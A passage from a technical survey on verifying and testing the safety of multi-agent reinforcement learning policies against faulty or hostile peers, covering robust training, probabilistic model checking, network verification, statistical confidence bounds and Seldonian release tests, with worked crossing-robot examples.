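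Li, Guo and colleagues tested their method on a small matrix game, a foraging task in which agents must cooperate to collect food, and a StarCraft battle of four units against three. They attacked each agent in turn, with five random seeds. Averaged over several kinds of attack, their method earned 5.81%, 5.88% and 25.45% more reward than the other methods on the three tasks, though these figures don't measure safety.

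Mutual-information regularisation, a 2025 alternative, needs no adversary in training. It penalises agents whose actions depend strongly on what they observe, including what their peers do, so a misbehaving teammate has less influence on them. The penalty could be harmful in a safety task, because a robot that reacts less to its peers may brake late when one gets in its way.

### Choosing when a teammate fails

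An adversary that interferes at every step can make agents too cautious, according to Mguni and colleagues. Their method, MARTA, adds a *Switcher* that decides at each step whether a teammate should fail and which one. An adversary then controls the faulty agent, either at random or to do the most harm. The Switcher tries to maximise

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\,\big(R_t + c\, I_t\big)\Big]$$

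where $R_t$ is the team's reward, $I_t$ is 1 if an agent fails at step $t$ and 0 otherwise, and $c$ is now the price of causing a failure. If a failure in an empty corridor would cost the team 1 point and one at a busy junction would cost 30, a Switcher with $c = 5$ causes failures only at the junction. In a traffic task, it learned to concentrate them at junctions, entrances and exits. If $c$ is close to zero, it can cause failures everywhere, and the agents become overcautious again.

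A second version replaces the penalty on failures with a fixed limit on their number over the whole of training. The Switcher tracks how many remain, so it learns to save failures for when they do the most damage. For both versions, Mguni and colleagues prove that learning converges to a unique worst-case value if the agents use tables of values. For the penalty version, they extend the result to simple linear approximations. The proofs do not cover the neural networks in their experiments.

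The table shows the average final return of teams that trained with QMIX, a common algorithm for cooperative agents, with and without MARTA. Agents also failed at random times during these tests, and each figure is an average of three training runs.

| Task | QMIX | With MARTA |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic Junction | −54.2 | −48.2 |
| Level-Based Foraging | 0.65 | 0.94 |
| SimpleTag (pursuit) | 395.3 | 479.8 |
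| StarCraft, 3 units | 1.14 | 2.45 |
| StarCraft, 8 units | 4.18 | 4.57 |

The last difference is about as large as the variation between runs. Mguni and colleagues also compared MARTA with Li, Guo and colleagues' Bayesian method. The two methods did about equally well when the same agent failed throughout, but MARTA did better when the failures moved from agent to agent.

In Traffic Junction, MARTA also reduced the share of episodes with at least one collision, which is what a limit on accident probability would cap. But MARTA has no cost limit, and its proofs do not bound this share. Mguni and colleagues reported at a 2026 machine learning conference that the trained agents need no extra component and run as fast as before, which gives MARTA a speed advantage over a shield.

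### Why robust reward is not enough

A policy can have the best worst-case reward and still be unsafe. Suppose the crossing robot trains against all peers that yield independently with probability at least 0.95, and each collision deducts 5 points from its reward. Driving straight saves 10 points per run compared with waiting and loses at most 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 points to collisions on average, so its worst-case gain is 7.5 points. Robust training therefore favours driving straight, even though the risk of a collision can reach 40%. It would favour waiting only if the penalty exceeded 20 points per collision.

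Adding a cost limit solves this problem only if training finds the worst peer, and a learned adversary may miss it. If the adversary raises the expected cost to 0.08, the true worst case is at least 0.08 and could still be above a limit of 0.1. A policy is therefore unsafe if the adversary pushes its expected cost over the limit, but it may also be unsafe when the adversary fails to do so.

### Choosing the uncertainty set

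Even a perfect search covers only the peers in the set, and a larger set can leave the robot with fewer options. In the crossing example, suppose the robot may drive straight through some crossings but must wait for an empty route at the others, and the probability of a collision must not exceed 10% per run. The table shows how many crossings it can drive straight through within that limit, against every peer that yields independently at each crossing with at least the given probability.

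| Lowest yield probability in the set | Straight crossings allowed | Worst-case risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 10 | 9.6% |
| 0.98 | 5 | 9.6% |
| 0.95 | 2 | 9.75% |
| 0.90 | 1 | 10% |
| Below 0.90 | 0 | 0% |

If the engineer chooses 0.99 and the peer drops to 0.95, the change falls outside the set and the risk is 40%. If the engineer chooses 0.95 and the robot needs at least three straight crossings to finish before its battery runs out, no acceptable policy exists. More training will not help, and a Lagrangian method would keep raising the penalty. The engineer has to shorten the task, improve the robot or justify excluding some peers.

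Li, Guo and colleagues exclude teams in which everyone is hostile, because an attacker is unlikely to control every agent and preparing for it makes policies too conservative. This is a reasonable argument about average reward. Under a limit on the probability of an accident, the engineer also has to count the excluded cases:

$$\Pr(\text{accident}) \;\le\; \Pr(\text{peer outside } B) \;+\; \max_{\pi_{-i} \in B} \Pr(\text{accident})$$

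If 1% of runs involve a peer outside the set, the risk allowed from peers inside it falls to at most 9%. With a lowest yield probability of 0.99, ten straight crossings carry a risk of 9.6%, which is now too high, while nine carry 8.6%. Excluding the rare peers therefore lowers the robot's limit from ten crossings per run to nine.

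## Checking by proof: model checking with free or uncertain peers

A model checker searches every possibility in its model, so it finds the most harmful peer that its model allows, which an adversary used during training may miss. To check a finished policy, an engineer fixes that policy in the model, leaves the peers' choices open, and has the model checker calculate the highest probability of a violation.

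Let $x_k(s)$ be the highest probability of reaching an unsafe state within $k$ steps from state $s$. It is 1 in unsafe states. In all other states, $x_0(s) = 0$ and

$$x_k(s) = \max_{a_{-i}} \sum_{a_i} \pi_i(a_i \mid s) \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, a_i, a_{-i})\, x_{k-1}(s')$$

where $\pi_i$ is the finished policy. The maximum ranges over the joint actions of all the peers, so it allows for peers that conspire. Peers that randomise, remember the past or keep learning cannot do more harm than this, because the calculation already uses the most harmful joint action in every state. AMARL's calculation, by contrast, assumes that every robot follows the plan.

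### The same crossing in different models

If the engineer fixes the peers' policies too, no choices remain and the model becomes a Markov chain, in which each state has a probability for every next state. *Turn-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model Checking* (2025) uses this construction for games in which agents move one at a time. A result from this model holds only for the peer policies it includes. Leaving the peers free gives a Markov decision process in which the peers make all the decisions, or a game if the agent's own policy is open as well. The engineer can also replace exact transition probabilities with ranges, for instance when nobody knows exactly how often a motor stalls.

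Suppose the delivery robot stalls on the crossing with probability 0.001 each time it crosses. The table shows its highest collision risk over ten crossings under two policies: driving straight across, and starting only when the peer is too far away to reach the crossing before the robot would normally leave it.

| Model | Driving straight | Waiting for an empty route |
|---|---|---|
| Peer yields with probability 0.99 | 9.6% | 0.01% |
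| Peer free | 100% | 1.0% |
| Peer free, stall probability from 0.001 to 0.002 | 100% | 2.0% |

A free peer does not yield at the first crossing, and it drives into the cautious robot whenever that robot stalls. Both policies meet the 10% limit against the fixed peer, but only the cautious one meets it against a free peer. The free model can also be too pessimistic, because it lets the peer react to everything in the state, including things a real peer could not see.

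### Games with uncertain probabilities

*Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) combines free players with uncertain probabilities. "Concurrent stochastic game" is another name for a Markov game. In the paper's interval version, each transition probability has a lower and an upper bound, and an imaginary extra player called *nature* picks the actual probabilities within these bounds.

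In a zero-sum game, player 2 wants the opposite of what player 1 wants, and nature sides with player 2. Let $X$ be 1 if player 1 reaches its goal without a crash and 0 otherwise. The value of the game is then

$$V = \sup_{\sigma_1}\, \inf_{\sigma_2}\, \inf_{P}\; \mathbb{E}[X]$$

where $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the players' strategies and $P$ is nature's choice of probabilities. This is the highest probability of success that player 1 can guarantee.

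Because player 2 and nature want the same thing, He and Parker merge them into one opponent. After each joint action, the game passes through an extra state in which this opponent selects the probabilities. The result is an ordinary two-player game, and He and Parker prove that it has the same value as the interval game. Their program gets this value without building the extra states:

1. For each joint action, it finds nature's most harmful choice. It gives every outcome its lower bound, then assigns the remaining probability to the worst outcomes first.
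2. It solves a small game between the two players at each state. They choose simultaneously, so the best strategy may be to randomise.
3. It repeats both steps until the values settle, or for a set number of steps if the task has a time limit.

As an example of the first step, suppose a peer collides with probability 0.005 to 0.03, brakes late with probability 0.02 to 0.08, and stops cleanly with probability 0.90 to 0.97. Braking late leads to a collision 30% of the time. The lower bounds add up to 0.925, which leaves 0.075 to assign. In the worst case, 0.025 of this goes to collisions, raising them to their upper bound of 0.03, and the other 0.05 goes to late braking, raising it to 0.07. The worst-case collision risk is therefore 0.03 + 0.07 × 0.3 = 0.051.

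The value describes the best policy player 1 could have, not the one it learned. To check a particular policy, the engineer has to remove player 1's other options from the model. The value for the best policy is still useful, because if even that policy breaks the limit, more training will not help.

He and Parker also require each transition either to be impossible under every choice by nature or to have a lower bound above zero, which keeps the calculation tractable. A range of 0 to 0.05 for the probability that the peer fails to yield breaks this rule, but raising the lower bound to 0.0001 satisfies it without changing the worst case. A bigger problem arises if the engineer believes that the peer never reverses and gives reversing a probability of zero, because the model then doesn't cover a peer that starts to reverse.

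### The lowest acceptable yield probability

Suppose the peer's yield probability can be anywhere from 0.95 to 0.99 at each crossing. If the robot drives straight across and never stalls, its worst-case risk with $k$ crossings to go is

$$x_k = \max_{0.95 \le p \le 0.99} \big[(1-p) + p\,x_{k-1}\big], \qquad x_0 = 0$$

The expression in brackets falls as $p$ rises, so nature picks 0.95 every time. The risk over ten crossings is therefore about 40%, the same as for a peer with a fixed probability of 0.95. Whether the 10% limit holds depends only on the lowest probability in the range, which must be at least about 0.9895, the threshold from the original crossing example.

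The probability of yielding can change at each crossing, so the result also covers a peer that drifts within the range. However, showing that a peer stays above 0.9895 takes a lot of data. If the true probability is 0.99, a one-sided 95% confidence bound would typically need about 116,000 observed crossings to exceed that threshold.

This model treats the peer as part of the environment, with no aims of its own. Nature controls only one number, between 0.95 and 0.99. But a peer that saves time by not yielding might stop yielding altogether, which no value in that range represents. The engineer then has to model the peer as a player that can choose to yield or go, and the risk of driving straight rises to 100%. The model can also combine the two, with the peer choosing whether to brake and nature setting the probability that the brakes work.

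### Why a robust equilibrium may not exist

Most peers are not trying to cause accidents, so treating them as opponents can be too cautious. For players with separate goals, He and Parker look for a *robust equilibrium*, a pair of strategies that remains an equilibrium under any probabilities the model allows.

Such a pair may not exist. Suppose a peer can take route A or route B to its depot, and each is clear with a probability between 0.90 and 0.98. The peer does best by always taking the route that is clear more often, so any strategy, including a random mixture, is not the best for some probabilities in that range. An equilibrium exists for each exact choice of the two probabilities, but no single strategy is part of an equilibrium for all of them. Using a game of this form, He and Parker prove that such a pair may not exist.

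This does not affect the zero-sum guarantee, which still exists in such a game.

### Model sizes and running times

He and Parker added their method to PRISM-games and tested it on existing benchmarks. They let each uncertain probability vary, usually by up to 0.01 in either direction, and ran the tests on a computer with an Apple M1 chip and 16 GB of memory. The table gives some of the verification times, excluding the time to build the models. Aloha is a protocol that lets several devices share a radio channel.

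| Game | States | Exact probabilities | Intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two robots, zero-sum | 20,450 | 3.9 s | 7.2 s |
| Aloha, zero-sum | 2,237,981 | 78 min | 71 min |
| Two robots, equilibrium | 20,450 | 8.6 s | 48 min |
| Aloha with a deadline, equilibrium | 413,035 | 4.0 s | 55 min |

In the zero-sum robot game, robot 1 has 12 steps to reach its goal without crashing while the other robot works against it. Using intervals for the transition probabilities lowered the probability of success that robot 1 can guarantee from 0.52 to 0.42, so small errors in individual transitions can add up to a large effect.

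Using intervals at most roughly doubled the time needed to solve zero-sum games, and sometimes reduced it because the values settled sooner. Computing equilibria often took hundreds of times longer, and for one robot task the program found no robust equilibrium. The number of actions affected the time more than the number of states. A zero-sum network game with 104,897 states and up to 16 actions for one side took 62 minutes, while an Aloha game with 413,035 states and at most four actions per side took five minutes.

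Some of the reported values look wrong for a worst case. In the largest Aloha game, one side minimises an expected cost, which is 4.65 with exact probabilities and 4.54 with intervals. The intervals contain the exact probabilities, so the worst case cannot be below 4.65. The program seems to have chosen probabilities that favour the player. The probabilities of success, such as the robot's 0.42, change in the right direction. Before using the program to check a cost limit, an engineer should try it on a small game with a known answer.

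The method handles only two sides, so if a game has more than two agents, they have to form two coalitions. This is a small limitation for a safety check, because all the peers can form one coalition.

### Turning a neural network into a finite model

PRISM-games needs a finite model that specifies what the policy does in every state. If the environment has few enough states, a program can query the policy network in each one. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) builds a model from the policy and checks it with Storm. But each additional robot multiplies the number of states, and continuous sensor readings can take infinitely many values.

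Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, trained decision trees to imitate the networks that control a team of drones, then translated the trees into PRISM code. The drones look for three targets on a 20 × 20 grid and exchange messages from a list of 128 codes. With five drones, the trees chose the same action as the networks in 97.9% of test situations. Farooq and Iqbal calculated a collision probability for each pair of drones and added these up, which gives an upper limit on the team's collision probability if the figure for each pair is correct. The total was 0.3%, below the permitted 1%. In 10,000 simulated episodes with the original networks, the collision rate was 0.2%. The check took 18 minutes for three drones, 52 minutes for five and 3 hours 46 minutes for seven.

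The simulation supports the result, but there is no proof that the result carries over from the trees to the networks. Farooq and Iqbal's bound adds the 2.1% disagreement rate once for each of the 200 steps in an episode. This gives 4.2, which is useless as a limit because a probability can't exceed 1. For the bound to add no more than 0.7 percentage points, the trees and networks could disagree only about once in 29,000 decisions.

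The drones outside each pair follow statistics from 1,000 runs of the same trained team, so the result does not cover any change of peer. Even for the original team, Farooq and Iqbal allow an error of up to 0.08 percentage points per pair. They state that seven drones would still stay well below the 1% limit, but seven drones form 21 pairs, and the allowed errors add up to as much as 1.68 percentage points (21 × 0.08).

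### Checking the network itself

Other tools analyse the network directly. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) describes checks of single decisions, such as whether a robot with an obstacle straight ahead could choose "forward" if its sensor readings are slightly off. Exact checks are NP-hard, and in the worst case their running time grows exponentially with the size of the network.

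Faster tools calculate a range that contains every possible output, but this range can be much too wide. For example, if $x$ is between 0 and 1, then $x - x$ is always 0, but a tool that tracks only ranges gets −1 to 1. When the range includes an unsafe action, the result doesn't show whether the network can ever output it. The tool then has to split the inputs into smaller ranges and repeat the calculation, possibly a huge number of times.

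A safe choice at each moment does not rule out a collision later, and the excess width accumulates over many steps. In *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025) check networks with memory over a sequence of steps, for everything the environment might do, which an engineer could extend to include a free peer. For a simulated moon lander with two layers of 32 memory units, checking the tilt took at most 0.1 seconds after one step and between 396 and 553 seconds after ten. No algorithm can settle every property that has no time limit, but the method sometimes succeeds by finding a set of safe states that the system never leaves. They also tested teams of two and four agents, but checked whether the first agent reaches a landmark, not whether agents collide.

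Checking each agent's network separately avoids the joint state space, but Marzari and colleagues leave open when this is enough to show that a team is safe. In the earlier example where two agents each pick 0 or 1, picking 1 is unsafe only if both do. Separate checks would therefore need a contract specifying which agent may pick 1. Marzari and colleagues also list verification against strategic opponents as an open challenge.

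Two other approaches limit what has to be checked. *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2026) transfers controllers and their safety certificates from small systems to large ones. *Probabilistic Model Checking for Strategic Equilibria-based Decision Making* (2022) describes games in which each agent chooses from a finite list of actions and uses neural networks only to perceive its surroundings, so peers can be players in the game.

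### A proof that leaves the other driver free

In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) use the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove that a control rule prevents collisions between a car and a free peer on a trip of any length. Their model has two cars in one lane. The peer may choose any acceleration within its physical limits at any time, and the controlled car reacts at least once every $T$ seconds.

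When the controlled car is behind, the rule assumes that the other car will brake as hard as it can. Suppose both cars travel at 30 metres per second. The other car can brake at up to 8 metres per second squared, and the controlled car can rely on 5. Their stopping distances are 56.25 and 90 metres, and the controlled car travels another 30 metres if it takes one second to react. It therefore needs a gap of more than 63.75 metres to keep its present speed. The proof does not require the other car to drive sensibly, but it does require that the car cannot brake harder than assumed. If a replacement car could brake at 10 metres per second squared, the gap would have to be more than 75 metres.

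A 3.6-hour check then showed that a trained network does not always obey the rule. It found many situations in which the network's choice was unsafe. In the simulator, these situations led to 538 crashes in the default traffic and 3,593 in a second setting, presumably with the car ahead braking. An improved network also failed the check.

They also found that the simulator did not match its written specification. In the specification, "brake" always slows the car, but in the simulator's default configuration it only lowers the target speed by one step. A car travelling at 10 with a target of 20 would get a new target of 15 and speed up. A proof based on the specification would not apply to that car, so they trained their networks with a different setting.

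### What a successful proof depends on

A successful check covers every peer behaviour in the model, including behaviour that nobody has observed. The table lists the premises the check depends on and changes that would make them false.

| Premise | Example of a change that breaks it |
|---|---|
| The model includes every move the peers can make | A replacement has stronger brakes |
| The true probabilities stay within their intervals | A wet floor makes the robot stall more often |
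| The number of peers stays the same | The operator adds a robot |
| The deployed policy is the one in the model | The agent continues to learn |
| The run starts in a state that the check covered | Drones start close together instead of at random positions |
| The run is no longer than the check assumed | The robot makes an eleventh crossing |
| The model marks every harmful state as unsafe | The robot avoids the peer by driving off a loading dock |

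A small change can be enough to push the risk over the acceptable limit. If the peer yields with the lowest acceptable probability, about 0.9895, an eleventh crossing raises the risk from 10% to 10.9%. Reacting to a peer can also cause a different violation. In an example from *Verse* (2026), a drone moves down to avoid another drone and enters a forbidden region. A check for collisions alone would have missed this.

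A model checker can also underestimate risk by stopping its calculation too early. Many programs stop when another round of calculation barely changes the result. Suppose a robot has a one-in-ten-million chance of colliding at each step and the same chance of finishing its task. Its true risk of collision is 50%, but the first round changes the result by only one in ten million. A program that stops at changes below one in a million would therefore report almost no risk. Safety checks should use methods that calculate both a lower and an upper limit on the answer.

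A check can fail even when the policy is safe, because ranges that are too wide may include violations that the real network could never cause. With an exact model, the model checker can produce a peer behaviour that breaks the limit, which engineers can replay in a simulator.

Engineers can deal with some of these premises in advance, for example by freezing the policy or by checking for more peers than they plan to use. But if the model leaves out a move that a peer can make, no calculation on the model can reveal the omission, so someone has to observe the real machines to find it.

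## Checking by test: unfamiliar, faulty and hostile peers

Tests can expose behaviour that nobody thought to put in a model, because they run the agent with real peers or detailed simulations of them. But a test covers only the peers that take part, so its value depends mostly on how engineers choose them.

### Designing the test

For the crossing robot, a test could go as follows:

1. The engineers write down the requirement and the peer assumption $B$. They also fix the number of runs and the pass mark, because testers who keep adding runs until the result looks good will eventually pass an unsafe robot.
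2. They decide how often each kind of peer should appear. A proof covers every peer in a set, but a sampling test needs a probability for each one, and its result holds only for that mixture.
3. They divide the peers into separate groups for training, for tuning and for the final test.
4. They vary the number of peers and make some of them stall, lose a sensor or change their policy during a run.
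5. For every run, they record which peers took part, whether the robot broke the requirement, how close it came to doing so, and its reward.

*JaxAHT* (2026), a software library for research on ad hoc teamwork, uses separate groups of teammates for training, tuning and testing. The researchers tried up to 140 settings of each algorithm on each task, chose the best with the tuning group, and then measured its performance with the test group. Some of the test teammates follow hand-written rules, some learned by reinforcement learning, and some imitate people. The researchers built one of the human-like teammates from recordings of 1,299 games by 180 people. No algorithm did best on every task, so a good result in one environment is weak evidence about another.

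The final group can be used only once. If the robot fails and the engineers repair it, the failure has influenced the design, so the next final test needs new peers.

### How unfamiliar the test peers are

New peers in a test can still closely resemble those used in training. *Assistax* (2025), a set of simulated tasks in which a robot assists a person, makes this unlikely. It trains the robot with only five simulated people, chosen for their strong preference for speed, and then tests it with 625 others.

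In *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, Jing, Li and colleagues (2026) trained agents to play a cooking game with partners trained by reinforcement learning, then tested them with partners that follow hand-written rules. The agents were supposed to work out each partner's habits from earlier episodes, but they often did worse than random baselines and showed no clear improvement as they gained experience with a partner. Each partner kept the same policy throughout, and a partner that changes midway would presumably be even harder to cope with.

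Some research on ad hoc teamwork involves no new peers. In *RecBayes*, Ribeiro, Oren and colleagues (2025) train an agent to recognise which of several known teams it has joined, and they explicitly exclude entirely new teammates. Their test replaces a random member of a working team with the agent. This imitates a replacement in the field well, but the agent has encountered the team before.

Testers should change one thing at a time so they can tell whether unfamiliar peers caused a drop in performance. *PACT* (2025) describes a test that varies how many teammates are outside the agent's control. The hardest version builds teams the same way but draws the teammates from groups whose training rewards were new to the agent.

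### Counting violations as well as reward

These benchmarks mostly measure how well a team does its task, so a team can score highly while constantly violating safety limits. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) tested single agents for 10,000 episodes each. A simulated four-legged robot trained by an algorithm without a cost limit completed its task in 98.5% of episodes but exceeded its safety budget in 99.8%. The robot completed the task in 99.2% of episodes and never exceeded the budget when the same algorithm had a cost limit. But another algorithm with a cost limit exceeded the budget in 80% of episodes, even though the test allowed four times as much cost as training had.

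Tests should also count unfinished tasks, because a robot that never leaves its charging bay has no collisions. GS and colleagues therefore count an episode as a failure if the agent exceeds its safety budget or does not complete its task. Engineers should count the two kinds of failure separately, since a collision is worse than a late delivery.

GS and colleagues also tested the effect of faults. A wheeled robot failed in 2.9% of episodes under normal conditions and 3.0% with noise in its actions. With the same level of noise in both its actions and its sensors, it failed in 68%. A test that added noise only to the robot's actions would have missed this increase. The researchers leave tests with several agents to future work.

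### What a clean record proves

Suppose a robot has $k$ violations in $n$ independent runs. The standard upper limit on its true violation rate, the Clopper–Pearson bound that GS and colleagues use, is the value of $p$ that solves

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{n}{j} p^{j} (1-p)^{n-j} = \delta$$

The left-hand side is the probability of seeing $k$ or fewer violations if the true rate is $p$. For 95% confidence, $\delta$ is 0.05. If there were no violations, the equation becomes $(1-p)^n = 0.05$, so

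$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With no violations, the 95% upper confidence bound on the violation rate is 13.9% after 20 runs and 5.8% after 50 (*Physical AI*, 2026). After 300 runs it falls to about 1%, but one violation in those 300 raises it to about 1.6%, and three raise it to about 2.6%. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, engineers need about 30,000 runs without a violation.

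A robot should pass only if this bound is within the permitted failure rate. One of GS and colleagues' simulated cars failed in 4.6% of episodes, below the permitted 5%, but it did not pass because the bound was 5.1%.

The calculation requires independent runs. *Physical AI* warns that robot trials can be correlated because they share equipment, operators or a continuous period of use. Episodes that share a peer can be correlated too. If the engineers run 300 episodes with one peer, the 1% bound applies only to that peer. If they run 60 episodes with each of five randomly chosen peers, they have only five independent samples of the peer population. Even if no violations occur, up to 45% of that population could be dangerous, since $1 - 0.05^{1/5} \approx 0.45$.

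Using a new random peer for each of the 300 runs gives a 1% bound on the violation rate across the whole population. But one peer in a hundred could still cause a collision every time.

### How an average hides a dangerous peer

Suppose the engineers test the crossing robot with twenty peers. Nineteen always yield. The twentieth yields with probability 0.90, so the robot's risk of colliding with it is $1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 65\%$ per run. The average risk over all twenty is about 3.3%, well within the limit of 10%.

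More runs won't reveal the problem if the engineers only look at the total. With 15 runs per peer, they would expect about ten collisions in 300 runs. The upper bound on the collision rate is about 5.6%, so the robot passes. But nearly all the collisions involve the same peer, and an operator who buys that model will have a collision in about two out of three runs.

Such averages are normal in research on unfamiliar teammates, where the usual score is the mean return over all test teammates, weighted equally. *PACT* averages its final results over both the groups of teammates and the number of teammates.

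*JaxAHT* also divides each return by the best one known for that teammate, so that an agent doesn't get a low score just because its teammate is weak. This is fair when comparing algorithms, but a safety test should not do it, because a collision can injure someone even if no robot could have avoided it.

The obvious remedy is to report results for each peer separately and apply the limit to the worst one. The confidence level then needs a small correction, because each additional bound is another chance of error. If ten peers have 300 clean runs each, and all ten bounds are to hold together with 95% confidence, each bound needs 99.5% confidence, which raises it from about 1% to about 1.75%.

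Separate results cannot reveal a dangerous peer that the sample missed. If one peer in a hundred is dangerous, a random sample of twenty has an 82% chance of including none. Engineers therefore also need to search deliberately for dangerous cases. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) did this with a simulated delivery vehicle in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*. They ran 500 trials with random starting positions and 250 in which the vehicle started close to an obstacle.

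| Measure | Required | Random starts | Starts near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials that reached the goal | At least 60% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Average steps in unsafe zones | At most 20 | 15.5 | 23.5 |
| Trials with a collision | At most 10% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The vehicle met all three requirements with random starts but only one when it started near the obstacle. Even the random-start result is weaker than it looks, because a success rate of 60.8% over 500 trials shows with 95% confidence only that the true rate is above about 57%. Also, the limit on time in unsafe zones applies to every mission, but an average of 15.5 steps doesn't rule out single missions with far more than 20.

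Just as a test can start near the obstacle, tests with peers can use a list of difficult situations, such as a peer that stalls on the crossing or two peers that arrive together. Adversaries from fault-based training can help find others.

### Releasing a policy only if it passes

Engineers usually test a policy after choosing it. In the *Seldonian* approach, which Thomas and colleagues proposed in 2019, the learning algorithm includes the test. It returns a policy only if the data show with high confidence that the policy meets the requirement, and otherwise returns "No Solution". *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Zorzi, Castellini and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to an agent with unfamiliar teammates.

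Their algorithm starts with a log of past runs, several candidate policies and a list of possible teammate types. It then takes these steps:

1. It splits the log into two parts.
2. With the first part, it estimates how the environment behaves and which type on the list best explains each teammate's actions.
3. With the second part, it estimates the safety score each candidate policy would have achieved.
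4. It calculates a lower bound on each candidate's true score and rejects the candidate if the bound is below the threshold.
5. It returns the remaining candidate with the highest estimated reward, or "No Solution" if none remains.

For the crossing robot, the score could be 1 for a run without a collision and 0 for a run with one. A threshold of 0.9 then corresponds to the 10% limit.

The third step has to judge a new policy from runs that used an old one. It does this by giving more weight to runs that the new policy would have been more likely to produce. In the simplest version, the estimate from one run is

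$$\hat g = g \prod_{t} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

where $g$ is the score of the logged run and $a_t$ is the agent's own action. Suppose the old policy drove straight across at half the crossings and the new one would do so at 90%. Each straight crossing in the log then multiplies the weight by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and each wait multiplies it by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. A run with ten straight crossings has a weight of about 357, while one with five of each has a weight of about 0.006. A few runs therefore dominate the estimate and make it unreliable.

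Zorzi and colleagues reduce this problem with a *doubly robust* estimate, which predicts the scores with the model from the second step, then corrects those predictions with the weighted log. If the algorithm picks the wrong teammate type, the estimate becomes less precise but stays correct on average, because the agent's old policy is known.

One way to do the fourth step is Student's t-test. In its standard form, a candidate passes if

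$$\bar g - t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}} \;\ge\; d$$

where $\bar g$ is the mean of the $n$ estimates, $s$ is their standard deviation and $d$ is the threshold. The factor $t$ depends on the required confidence, and is larger when there are more candidates. Suppose there is one candidate, with a mean score of 0.93 over 1,000 runs. If $s$ is 0.255, as it would be if the robot had driven those runs itself, the bound at 95% confidence is about 0.917 and the policy passes. If the weights raise $s$ to 2, the bound falls to about 0.83 and the result is "No Solution".

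The t-test assumes that the mean is roughly normally distributed, which may be false for small samples. Zorzi and colleagues also tested a stricter bound that does not need this assumption but requires more data.

Tests of the algorithm used three games. In the first, three agents had to choose the same action to advance, and the safety score measured how often they agreed. The algorithm never returned a policy that failed the requirement, even with a log of only 20 episodes. A version without the safety test returned a failing policy in 10% to 25% of cases. In a two-player form of blackjack, the algorithm needed at least 5,000 games to return policies regularly. With very small logs, the t-test occasionally accepted a policy that failed the requirement. In a foraging game with more than 31,000 state-action combinations, the algorithm returned a policy about 75% of the time after 10,000 episodes,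 and never one that failed the requirement.

These results support the method, but none of the scores measured accidents. The teammates' true policies were also always on the list, and they never changed.

### When teammates change after the test

The weights in the Seldonian test include only the agent's own action probabilities. They should also include the teammates' action probabilities, once for the new runs and once for the logged ones. These cancel out only because Zorzi and colleagues assume that the teammates act exactly as they did when the log was made.

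If the crossing peer starts to yield less often after the test, the policy's certificate may no longer be valid, but the algorithm doesn't withdraw it. To repeat the test, the engineers need a log of runs with the changed peer, which could require thousands of episodes. Until they have that log, the robot should use its cautious policy.

The new policy may itself change how teammates behave. Zorzi and colleagues assume that a teammate's choices do not depend on which policy the agent uses. If teammates do react to the new policy, the log no longer shows how they will behave. A short trial of the policy where collisions are harmless would provide some evidence of whether they react.

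Zorzi and colleagues mention an extension from 2020 that handles environments that change over time, but it was not designed for teams.

### Hostile peers and normal rewards

None of these bounds apply to an attacker, who picks the worst moment instead of a random one. Engineers have to search for harmful behaviour, and *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* shows that reward can be the wrong quantity to watch during that search.

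The researchers attacked teams trained to keep their safety cost low. They slightly altered what a few randomly chosen agents observed, so that those agents' actions raised the team's cost. The other agents' observations stayed correct, and the attack accounted for their attempts to compensate. The tests covered a running robot whose parts are controlled by separate agents, a robot hand that turns an object, and cars at an intersection.

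The table shows results for the robot hand with three of its six agents under attack. It also gives the cost when random noise of the same size replaced the attack. MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian are the two constrained algorithms by Gu and colleagues, and the other two algorithms work on similar principles.

| Algorithm | Normal reward | Reward under attack | Normal cost | Cost with random noise | Cost under attack |
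|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACPO | 526.3 | 537.6 | 66.1 | 128.8 | 129.8 |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 618.7 | 626.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 21.4 |
| WCMASAC | 632.9 | 634.9 | 7.2 | 8.1 | 26.3 |
| HASAC-Lagrangian | 542.7 | 552.4 | 26.9 | 46.9 | 46.8 |

The attack raised the cost for every algorithm, but the average reward stayed near normal and rose slightly, so an operator who watched only the reward would have seen nothing wrong.

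For MACPO and HASAC-Lagrangian, random noise raised the cost about as much as the attack did, but it also reduced their reward by 5% to 8%, which someone might have noticed. It barely changed the cost for MAPPO-Lagrangian and WCMASAC. These two would therefore have done well in a test with random faults, although an attack could harm them much more.

The researchers also prove an upper bound on the extra expected cost from an attack at a single step:

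$$\Delta \;\le\; 2\,m^{2}\,\varepsilon\,L\,c\,\Big(p + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\Big)$$

Here $m$ is the number of compromised agents, $\varepsilon$ is the largest permitted change to an observation, and $L$ measures how strongly the policies react to such changes. The constant $c$ limits one agent's influence on the cost, and $p$ is the highest probability of entering an unsafe state at the next step. The bound grows with the square of $m$, so three compromised agents give a bound nine times as high as one. The bound for an attack that lasts a whole episode has another term that grows with the cube of $m$.

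This limits the damage but does not predict how large it will be. In the robot hand task, going from one compromised agent to three raised the extra cost about 2.6 times for MAPPO-Lagrangian and 1.6 times for MACPO. The largest changes to observations were not always the most harmful, so testers should test changes of several sizes.

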